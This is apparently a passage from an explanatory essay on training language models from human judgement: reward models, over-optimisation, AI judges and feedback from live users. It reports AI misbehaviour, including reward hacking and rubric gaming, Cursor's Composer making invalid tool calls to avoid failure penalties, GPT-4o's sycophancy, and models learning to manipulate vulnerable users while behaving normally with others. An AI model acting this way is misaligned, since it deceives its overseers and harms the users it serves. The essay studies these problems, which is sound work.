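Several experiments support the idea that training selects something already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before the narrow training. When the researchers blocked these directions during training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the same activity to a copy that had not received the narrow training made it misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before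 the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

But the model may not be adopting a single evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test questions were to the training examples. The closer a question was to the training data, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, whereas a model that had changed its whole character should be malicious everywhere. The strength of the correlation averaged 0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

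Format also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. On average, this cut the misalignment by about half. They also found that the internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one in a model trained on insecure code.

These findings fit the general idea of a prior better than the idea of a single hidden villainous persona. Under either explanation, what the model learned earlier determines how broadly it generalizes from later training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the cause is still unsettled, partly because researchers' training set-ups differ too much for them to test their explanations against one another.

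Developers can often prevent misalignment by stopping training early, but only if they know what to look for. In five of the seven runs where an open model became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task. Harmless-looking data can also have side effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* mentions a study in which training on outdated bird names unexpectedly changed the identity a model took on.

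A developer who relies on a few human judgements must therefore also check what other behaviour those judgements selected. If 6 per cent of a model's answers are misaligned, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, and reading 50 answers of 300 words takes 42 minutes. If the fault appears in one answer in 10,000, the reviewer must read about 30,000 answers for the same chance, which takes 417 hours (arithmetic). The reviewer may still miss some faults, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that some attempted fixes only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests and then misbehaves when something in the conversation triggers it.

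## Making one human judgement train many model outputs

A training run can produce millions of answers, far more than people can read, so developers have people judge a small sample and use software to extend those judgements to the rest. They can train a reward model on people's choices, ask people only the questions that would teach the model most, or have experts write down their standards for an AI judge to apply.

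### Turning choices into scores

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a part that gives each answer a single score, r. They fit these scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula from the backflip experiment, written here in terms of the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

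Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0.5, and a person picks A. The formula gives that choice a probability of 43 per cent, so its surprise is 1.23 bits. Training adjusts the weights to make the choice less surprising. If A's score rises to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.1, the probability becomes 62 per cent and the surprise 0.68 bits. The same adjustment changes the scores of other answers that resemble A or B, which is how the model learns to score answers that nobody has compared.

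Only the gap matters, so adding 10 points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged.

A reward model can score far more answers than the number of comparisons it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, about a million in all. With the smallest dataset, that works out to roughly 1,750 scores per comparison. A larger model made the comparisons instead of people, but the ratio would be the same with human labels.

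### Why more scores add no information

Those million scores contain no more information about what people want than the 600 choices did, which is at most 600 bits. Anyone with those choices, the same starting weights and the same training procedure could reproduce every score. Similarly, the marks that software gave to 320,000 attempts from a single answer key contain no more information from people than the key did.

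The scores are still useful because a reward model combines people's choices with what it learned in pretraining. Suppose people prefer medical answers that admit uncertainty. If the model already recognises such admissions in any wording, it may need only a few choices to start rewarding them. It may also reward them in recipes. The choices about medical answers don't show whether people want that, and scoring more answers with the reward model won't either.

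*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested whether reusing the same labels can replace collecting new ones. Training a reward model on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve the answers it selected, but training it once on four times as many comparisons improved them substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

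### Training too hard against a reward model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI mainly wanted to know how far a developer can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and used the large model to score the same answers.

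Both scores rose at first. Then the large model's score peaked and fell, while the small model's kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

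Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement as d grows. The formula implies that quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

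A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain the rise and fall. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, and a person checking a few samples would probably see only those. But it gives its highest score to the rare third answer, which is the worst. The next table shows what happens when the reward model picks from more candidates:

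| Candidates | Average score (calculated) | Average true quality (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four candidates, the reward model can usually pick a first answer but rarely a third. With a hundred, it finds a third 87 per cent of the time.

Errors in a reward model cause this decline only when they favour some answers over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly.

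The decline can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions, using a reward that only approximated correctness. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. After training, the model's answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not measurably improve quality at a given distance from that model. They caution that this may depend on their settings.

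New labels should help more. Retraining the reward model on people's comparisons of the model's latest answers can correct errors that the earlier answers didn't reveal. A developer who wants to keep training therefore has to keep paying people to label. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing returns.

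People sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that copied their choices perfectly would copy those mistakes too. These experiments don't measure that problem. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The appearance fooled the people giving feedback, so the reward model learned to reward it.

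### How much training a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, later derived one. They prove that the improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, σ measures how much true quality varies between answers, and p is the chance that an answer from the dataset would also suit a new prompt.

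The formula combines two limits. The first, which involves K, holds because a model that has moved only a little from its starting point can't be much better than it was. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and the model has no evidence about any others. If quality follows a bell curve, even the best of a large number of answers is only a few standard deviations above average, and that distance grows very slowly as the number rises.

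In the most favourable case, where p is 1, the data limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 37 per cent. If p is 0.01, they raise it by 84 per cent (arithmetic).

The formula also suggests that developers can train harder against human judgements when they have more of them. K should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, because a smaller K wastes some of the labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n selection, ten times as many comparisons would support choosing from about ten times as many candidates (arithmetic).

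The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, although a reward model's purpose is to generalise to such answers. The predicted curve still fitted the experiments well, accounting for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best quality reached. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several experiments. A 70-billion-parameter reward model made the choices in place of people in every experiment, so the exact curve may differ with human choices.

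### Choosing the most informative question

A comparison teaches a reward model very little if the model could already predict the result. As training goes on, the model can predict more results, so people who compare random pairs spend much of their time confirming what it has already learned. Active learning tries to prevent this by choosing comparisons whose results the model can't yet predict.

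The simplest rule is to ask people to compare pairs of answers for which the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that either one will be preferred. But if two answers mean the same thing, the prediction will stay near 50 per cent however well the model is trained. A better rule is to choose pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree.

Suppose a developer keeps 100 versions of a model that predicts which of two answers a person will choose. For one pair of answers, every version gives answer A a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, so the person's choice provides no information about which versions are right. For another pair, half the versions give A a 90 per cent chance and half give it 10 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, but the choice provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right (1 − H(0.9), where H is the binary entropy in bits).

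In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied this idea to a 9-billion-parameter model from the company's Gemma family. They started with a version that had been pretrained and trained on demonstrations but had not been through RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science.

The standard method, which they call offline RLHF, collects every choice on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model, and only then trains the language model. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both models after every 64 choices, so that later comparisons used answers from the improved model. They made three further changes:

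1. They added a small positive amount to the training signal. The signal is normally p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that one answer beats another. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of winning gets +0.2, and its rival gets −0.2. The extra amount nudges both upwards. Without it, frequent updating improved the model for a while and then made it much worse.
2. They gave the reward model a way to measure its own uncertainty. They attached an ensemble of small networks that produced 100 alternative scores for each answer, which increased the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.
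3. They used this uncertainty to choose the questions. The language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. Software picked the pair on which the 100 alternative predictions varied most, and requested a choice on that pair only.

One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

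With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched the results of offline RLHF with 200,000, measured by how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's. If people had made the choices at 419 seconds each, labelling would have taken less than 1.2 working years instead of 11.6 (our calculation). At most one bit each, the new method's choices carried less than 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes.

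A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model trained on real human feedback, simulated all of these human choices and also judged the final answers. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn a larger model's preferences from far fewer questions, but people may be harder to learn from.

The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with 1 million choices matching 1 billion, by extrapolating from results that went no further than 200,000 choices. The researchers fitted a simple curve to each method's results and extended it, taking the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of choices tested. If the projection held for people, it would cut the labelling time from about 58,000 working years to 58 (arithmetic), so the projection would be worth testing.

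The tenfold gain comes partly from better questions and partly from frequent updating, which did much better than offline RLHF even when the questions weren't specially chosen. With frequent updating, a separate reward model was important, since the versions without one weren't competitive.

If people made the choices, they would have to work in step with the training. Twenty thousand choices in batches of 64 make 313 rounds. If 64 reviewers worked in parallel and each choice took 419 seconds, the rounds would take about 36 hours (arithmetic), plus the time to update the models. Informative pairs may also be harder to judge, which would make people's choices slower and less reliable.

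### How large the gains have been elsewhere

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier methods of choosing questions reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on a much narrower range of prompts.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports a sevenfold gain in a simpler setting. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments that match players with similar scores. It pairs the items whose comparison is hardest to predict, then updates the scores after each round. In a simulation with 100 items, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

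Those figures favour the tournament method because 100 items make only 4,950 different pairs, so the random method needed three or four comparisons of each pair on average. The items were numbers with simulated choices, so a choice about one item gave no information about similar ones. A reward model for language can generalise between similar answers, so random questions may waste less of people's time.

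*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested question selection on actual text and found a smaller benefit. With 1,400 choices, the reward model predicted 59.7 per cent of new choices correctly, against 56.1 per cent with ordinary sampling. With 3,500 choices, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, but these came from a single run. The model had only 70 million parameters, and again another model made the choices in place of a human.

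Results on larger models may be less favourable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares question selection with random selection for equal numbers of labels, and finds that random selection is hard to beat, possibly because a strong model's answers are already varied and relevant, so a random pair is often a good question. But the method it studied trains the language model directly on choices, without the separate reward model that Asghari and colleagues found important. Zhao and Jun (2026), however, report in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that their method needs fewer labels than existing selection methods on real preference datasets.

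A tenfold gain with real people is therefore plausible but unproven. No method of choosing questions can get more than one bit from a choice between two answers.

### Writing the judgement down

Experts can get past that limit by writing scoring guides for an AI judge to apply, as they already do for some reinforcement learning tasks.

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, shows how much this can get from experts' time. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test in Chinese, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 per conversation. That is about 185 criteria per doctor.

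Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Software then adds up the points for the criteria the answer meets and divides the total by the sum of all the positive points available.

Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the doctors give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 6 for a plain explanation, and −8 for advice to wait until tomorrow. An answer that explains the problem plainly and advises calling an ambulance scores 16/16, or 100 per cent. One that explains it plainly but advises waiting scores (6 − 8)/16, or −12.5 per cent. Judging each criterion separately shows what was wrong with an answer and whether it was acceptable, which comparing two answers does not.

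The doctors' criteria can be reused. Testing 20 models with one answer per conversation produces about 970,000 verdicts (arithmetic) without a doctor reading any of the answers. Other researchers can use the criteria too. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used an AI judge to apply 41,180 of them to 3,474 AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results.

As with a reward model, extra verdicts add no information about what doctors want. But the criteria contain much more of that information than choices would. If the average criterion has 15 words, the whole set contains about 3.6 million bits, roughly 90 times the most that the 40,476 choices in HelpSteer3-Preference could contain (arithmetic).

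More general standards can be applied to more answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), researchers grouped similar HealthBench criteria and, with help from medical experts, condensed them into 29 that developers can reuse for many questions. Written principles, such as those in Claude's constitution, are more general still and can apply to almost any answer. Developers can also break a constitution down into specific questions for the judge, as a method called QA-LIGN does.

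But a general standard leaves more to the AI judge. "Tell the user to call an ambulance" is easy to check, while "Show appropriate concern" requires the judge to decide what concern is appropriate, based on its own training. Leaving this detail to the AI saves the experts time but gives them less control over it.

### Where AI judges depart from people

AI judges became popular because people were too slow and expensive for routine testing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described having a model pick the better of two answers or score a single one, and warned that scores may shift if the developer changes the judge. By late 2026, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers were also using AI judges' verdicts to train reward models and filter synthetic data.

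On average, the judges can agree with people fairly well. HealthBench includes 60,896 grades from doctors to compare with those of its AI judge, GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports an agreement score of about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. If passes and failures were equally common and the errors balanced, the judge would agree with doctors about 71 per cent of the time (arithmetic). OpenAI says that doctors agree with one another about as often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

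Even with equal agreement, a single AI judge is less safe to train against than a group of doctors, because it can repeat the same mistake on every answer. Different doctors make partly different mistakes, which tend to average out. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several errors an AI judge can repeat, including favouring an answer for its position and changing the verdict when the instructions are reworded. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, reports that its one AI judge showed the biases already known from other research, and concludes that people remain the best judges of open-ended work.

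In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical scoring guides with such a judge, the cheap model GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, they tested Qwen3-8B on hard HealthBench questions and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72 per cent. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge may also be wrong, but a fixed bias couldn't explain why its score fell as the other rose.

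Yang and colleagues partly blame general criteria that appear in many scoring guides. If opening with a bulleted summary is enough to satisfy "well-organized", the model can earn those points on every question, whatever the answer says. The criteria that apply expert judgement to the most answers can therefore also be the easiest to exploit.

Their remedy is to hide a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no trick earns points every time. Hiding about half of them raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions. But the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak.

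Stopping training near the peak would avoid most of the damage, but a developer needs an independent judge to find the peak. The stronger model cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. Experts could do these checks instead. A sample of 400 expert verdicts would show how often experts disagree with the training judge, to within about 5 percentage points. Repeating this at all 30 checkpoints of a 600-step run would require 12,000 verdicts. At one minute each, they would take 200 hours, or about a tenth of a working year.

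## Learning from millions of users

People respond to chatbots without being paid, so human interaction may be scarce only when developers have to buy it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same number for ChatGPT alone, but the number may include other products, as OpenAI's figure of 1 billion did in July. These users produce a huge amount of text, but only a small part of it shows developers whether an answer was good.

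### How much users write

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent first-hand count of messages, covering the Free, Plus and Pro plans. In June 2025, people sent 2.6 billion messages a day. A month later, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day, or 1.6 trillion a year (arithmetic).

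The true number could be higher, because people use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

Turning messages into tokens requires an assumption about their length. The table uses three, with 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the middle case:

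| Assumed tokens per message | At the June 2025 rate, per year | With 1.2 billion users, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 50 | 48 trillion | 80 trillion |
| 200 | 192 trillion | 322 trillion |

In the middle case, users write nearly three times as much in a year as the 30 trillion tokens assumed earlier for pretraining, and OpenAI gets this text for the cost of running the service. Typing it at 30 words a minute would take about 17 million working years. That would cost about $128 billion at the $3.85 an hour that Kandpal and Raffel used to price pretraining text (arithmetic).

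However, people don't type everything they send. About a quarter of messages in mid-2025 were about writing, and two-thirds of those asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied. If each of those messages included 500 tokens of pasted text, the pasted text alone would average about 80 tokens across all messages. The true average could therefore be well above 50 tokens per message, but the extra text would be old essays and emails, not responses to the model.

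OpenAI also reports that its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, process more than 15 billion tokens a minute. That is almost 8 quadrillion a year, about 100 times the middle estimate for ChatGPT users. But the total counts everything that passes through the models, including text that software sends and, presumably, the models' own output.

### How much of it is judgement

Most messages are requests. Chatterji and colleagues classify 49 per cent as asking for information or advice, 40 per cent as asking for a piece of work, and 11 per cent as expressing something without asking for anything. Requests show what people want help with, which is useful for choosing training tasks, but they don't directly show whether the previous answer was good.

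Users give their clearest judgements through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but they rarely press them. In a sample of 1 in 10,000 conversations over a year, the researchers found about 60,000 answers with both a rating and a follow-up message they could classify. Multiplying by 10,000 suggests about 600 million such ratings, or roughly one for every 900 messages if volume rose steadily over the year. The true rate is higher because this count leaves out ratings at the end of a conversation.

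Because 86 per cent of these ratings were positive, each carries at most 0.58 bits on average, so a year's ratings could hold up to 350 million bits, or 44 megabytes. That is more than 8,000 times the maximum for the 40,476 choices in HelpSteer3-Preference.

Follow-up messages are far more common but much harder to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers, then replies "10 more". The user may have liked the first three or rejected all of them.

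The researchers had GPT-5 classify users' follow-up messages as showing satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then compared its labels with those of human annotators on public conversations. The kappa was only 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement. Agreement among the annotators was not much higher, at 0.20, so the difficulty lies largely in the messages. The annotators also couldn't see the chatbot's answers.

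After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the user's next message good as bad. After a thumbs-down, it was about equally likely to choose either label. If 86 per cent of the classified answers had a thumbs-up, these ratios imply that more than half of the messages labelled bad came after answers the user had liked, and that each label gave only about 0.085 bits of information about the rating.

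Even so, a very weak signal adds up over 1.6 trillion messages. The table assumes that one message in ten contains a reaction that software can classify:

| With 1.2 billion users, per year (calculated) | Number | Bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of user text | 80 trillion | 2.6–2.8 | about 220 trillion |
| Classified reactions | 160 billion | 0.085 | 14 billion |
| Thumbs up or down | 1.7 billion | 0.58 | 1 billion |

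The judgements come to less than a ten-thousandth of the text. Fourteen billion bits is still 1,400 times the 10 million assumed earlier for teaching conduct, but about a seventieth of the trillion a large model may retain from pretraining.

These totals also include the same information many times. If a million people complain about long introductions before the developer updates the model, the first thousand complaints contain nearly everything the developer needs to know about the problem.

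Reducing a complaint to "good" or "bad" also discards most of its information. "Shorter, and stop apologising" carries perhaps 20 bits, at 5 bits a word, and explains how to fix the answer. For *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) checked a sample of chatbot conversations by hand and found explicit feedback in as many as 30 per cent.

Retries and edits can be informative too. A user who asks for a second answer and keeps it has in effect compared two answers, but people also retry because they want variety or the connection failed. An edit shows exactly what the user would have preferred. But someone who copies a draft into an email usually edits it there, where the chatbot's developer can't see the changes. Code editors avoid this problem because the user sees the suggestion, accepts or rejects it, and makes later edits in the same program.

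### Training on live decisions in a code editor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published the clearest account of training on live users. Its Tab model predicts and suggests the programmer's next change. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab or rejects it by continuing to type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

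A bad suggestion interrupts the programmer, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Cursor illustrates the reward with a simple scheme that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when the programmer would accept it more than a quarter of the time. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated and considered factors such as the suggestion's size.

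This kind of reinforcement learning works best with reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor had to release new versions quickly. Releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next training step took about one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

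If programmers accept a quarter of suggestions, each decision yields at most 0.81 bits. Showing a suggestion for one request in ten would give programmers 40 million decisions a day. That works out to as many decisions every minute and a half as HelpSteer3-Preference contains in total. The decisions take little extra effort, because programmers have to look at the code anyway.

In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes a cycle that could produce a new version about every five hours. In tests with live users, the model's edits stayed in the code about 2 per cent more often, and users sent about 3 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These improvements are small, though the model was already in use when the company trained it this way.

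Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers had to monitor the model to find these problems, and then they changed the reward.

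### Learning from recorded conversations

Chatbot users don't press a Tab key to accept a response, so researchers have tried to learn from what users write next. Most have used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between a chatbot running on OpenAI's models and people who agreed to share their chats. These users are real, but they were responding to OpenAI's models and never respond to the model the researchers train.

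Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), a team led from Meta, tried two methods in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. In the first, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up. If someone asks for a recipe and then mentions that they have no oven, the model writes a version for the stove. The researchers then train the model to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. The second method summarises a user's earlier conversations as a short profile, and a reward model uses the profile to judge which of several new answers that person would like best.

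Both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following over the baselines. With a profile, the reward model can also treat differences in taste as differences between users rather than mistakes.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewriting step and the reward model. They show the model the user's follow-up and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. The change for each token is

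log π(token | conversation, follow-up) − log π(token | conversation)

where π is the probability the model gives the token. Suppose an email draft opens with small talk, and the user asks for it to come out. Without the follow-up, the model gave the opening phrase a probability of 20 per cent; with it, the probability falls to 1 per cent. That is a drop of 4.3 bits (log₂ 20), and training makes the phrase less likely in similar emails. Tokens that the complaint doesn't affect hardly change. (These probabilities are invented.)

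Using a complaint this way provides much more training signal than labeling the answer "bad", because it identifies which parts the user objected to. Much of the detail comes from how the model interprets the complaint, so the method needs a model that can already use feedback in conversation. Training this way on WildChat improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following.

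Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short test questions written by researchers, but not on longer, more complex ones. The usefulness of the feedback also depended heavily on how well the user had written the original request. When a request is vague, the user's complaint about the response may mostly reveal what they forgot to mention.

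So far, the evidence from live users comes mainly from programming, where people make frequent decisions about small pieces of work, while the evidence for ordinary conversation comes mainly from old logs. Nobody outside the large developers can test whether a general chatbot keeps improving when it is updated every few hours from its users' replies.

### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on live user ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged their anger and impulsiveness. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

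In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

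The user ratings probably weren't the whole cause, since OpenAI changed several things at once, but they could have contributed. Suppose 80 per cent of people give a thumbs-up to honest criticism of their business plan and 90 per cent give one to praise. Training would then move the model towards praise, even though most people liked both answers.

More users wouldn't have helped, because a larger sample measures the preference for praise more precisely without removing it. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the measurements looked good. In this case, a few experts' careful judgements were more useful than a much larger number of clicks.

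A model trained on ratings may also learn to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, but running the same experiment on them to find out would be unethical.

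### Whose judgement, and about what

ChatGPT has many users, but they are not a representative group. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46 per cent of the messages from adults who gave their age. The user base has since broadened. By June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country over the previous year.

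But counting feedback gives more weight to people who use ChatGPT a lot and to the few who rate answers. A developer can correct for age or country if users provide them. It is harder to correct for differences between people who rate answers and people who don't, because the developer has no ratings from the second group.

Users also can't judge everything they ask about. About 10 per cent of messages ask for tutoring or teaching, and a student who doesn't understand derivatives will have trouble spotting a mistake in an explanation of them. Chatterji and colleagues found about 2.7 good reactions for every bad one on technical help and only 1.7 on images and other media, compared with more than 7 for personal conversation. One possible reason is that people can see at once when code doesn't run or a picture looks wrong, while bad advice may seem fine for months. A high satisfaction score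 may therefore partly reflect how hard the errors are to see.

Few users will spend an hour checking a free answer, as the experts in *GDPval* did. Some will learn later that the answer was wrong, for example when the tax office writes to them or a customer complains. This information would be valuable, but the developer gets it only if those users come back and mention it.

Privacy rules exclude much of the best training material. OpenAI trains on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it doesn't train on those from business accounts. Lawyers, engineers and accountants who could judge expert work often do that work on business accounts. Only 27 per cent of messages from consumer accounts in June 2025 were about work. Cursor lets programmers switch on a privacy mode that keeps their code out of training.

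Consent can also change what a developer collects. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their conversations. It keeps conversations for up to five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. People who agree may differ from people who refuse, and both may leave out personal details if they know the company could train on what they write. A person who changes their mind can have a stored conversation deleted, but the developer can't easily remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

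Protecting users' privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Chatterji and colleagues never read a user's message, and had software remove personal details before other software classified the text. A researcher who finds a strange pattern therefore can't read a few hundred conversations to understand it.

### Why users arrive late

The main obstacle to users being a model's main teachers is therefore timing, not volume. People use a chatbot because it is already useful. Hardly anyone would spend an evening talking to a model that produces random words, though parents happily talk to babies who only babble. By the time a model has a billion users to learn from, it has already learned language, facts and most of its skills, so they are correcting a nearly finished product.

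Developers can use old conversations to train the next model from the start, so users may have some influence on its early development. But if the previous model was too wordy and the new one is too brief, the old complaints would push the new one to be even briefer.

Cursor's two-hour cycle comes closest to the way a teacher responds to what a pupil has just done. Its models had also learned to program before any user saw them, and Tab's users mainly taught it which suggestions were worth showing. To make users a main influence on how a model develops, a developer would have to keep training the same model for years, release it while it was still poor at many things, and let people's reactions determine what it learned next. This would be easiest to try with a model for a narrow task that people find useful even when it often fails. Programmers, for example, find code suggestions useful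 even though they ignore most of them.
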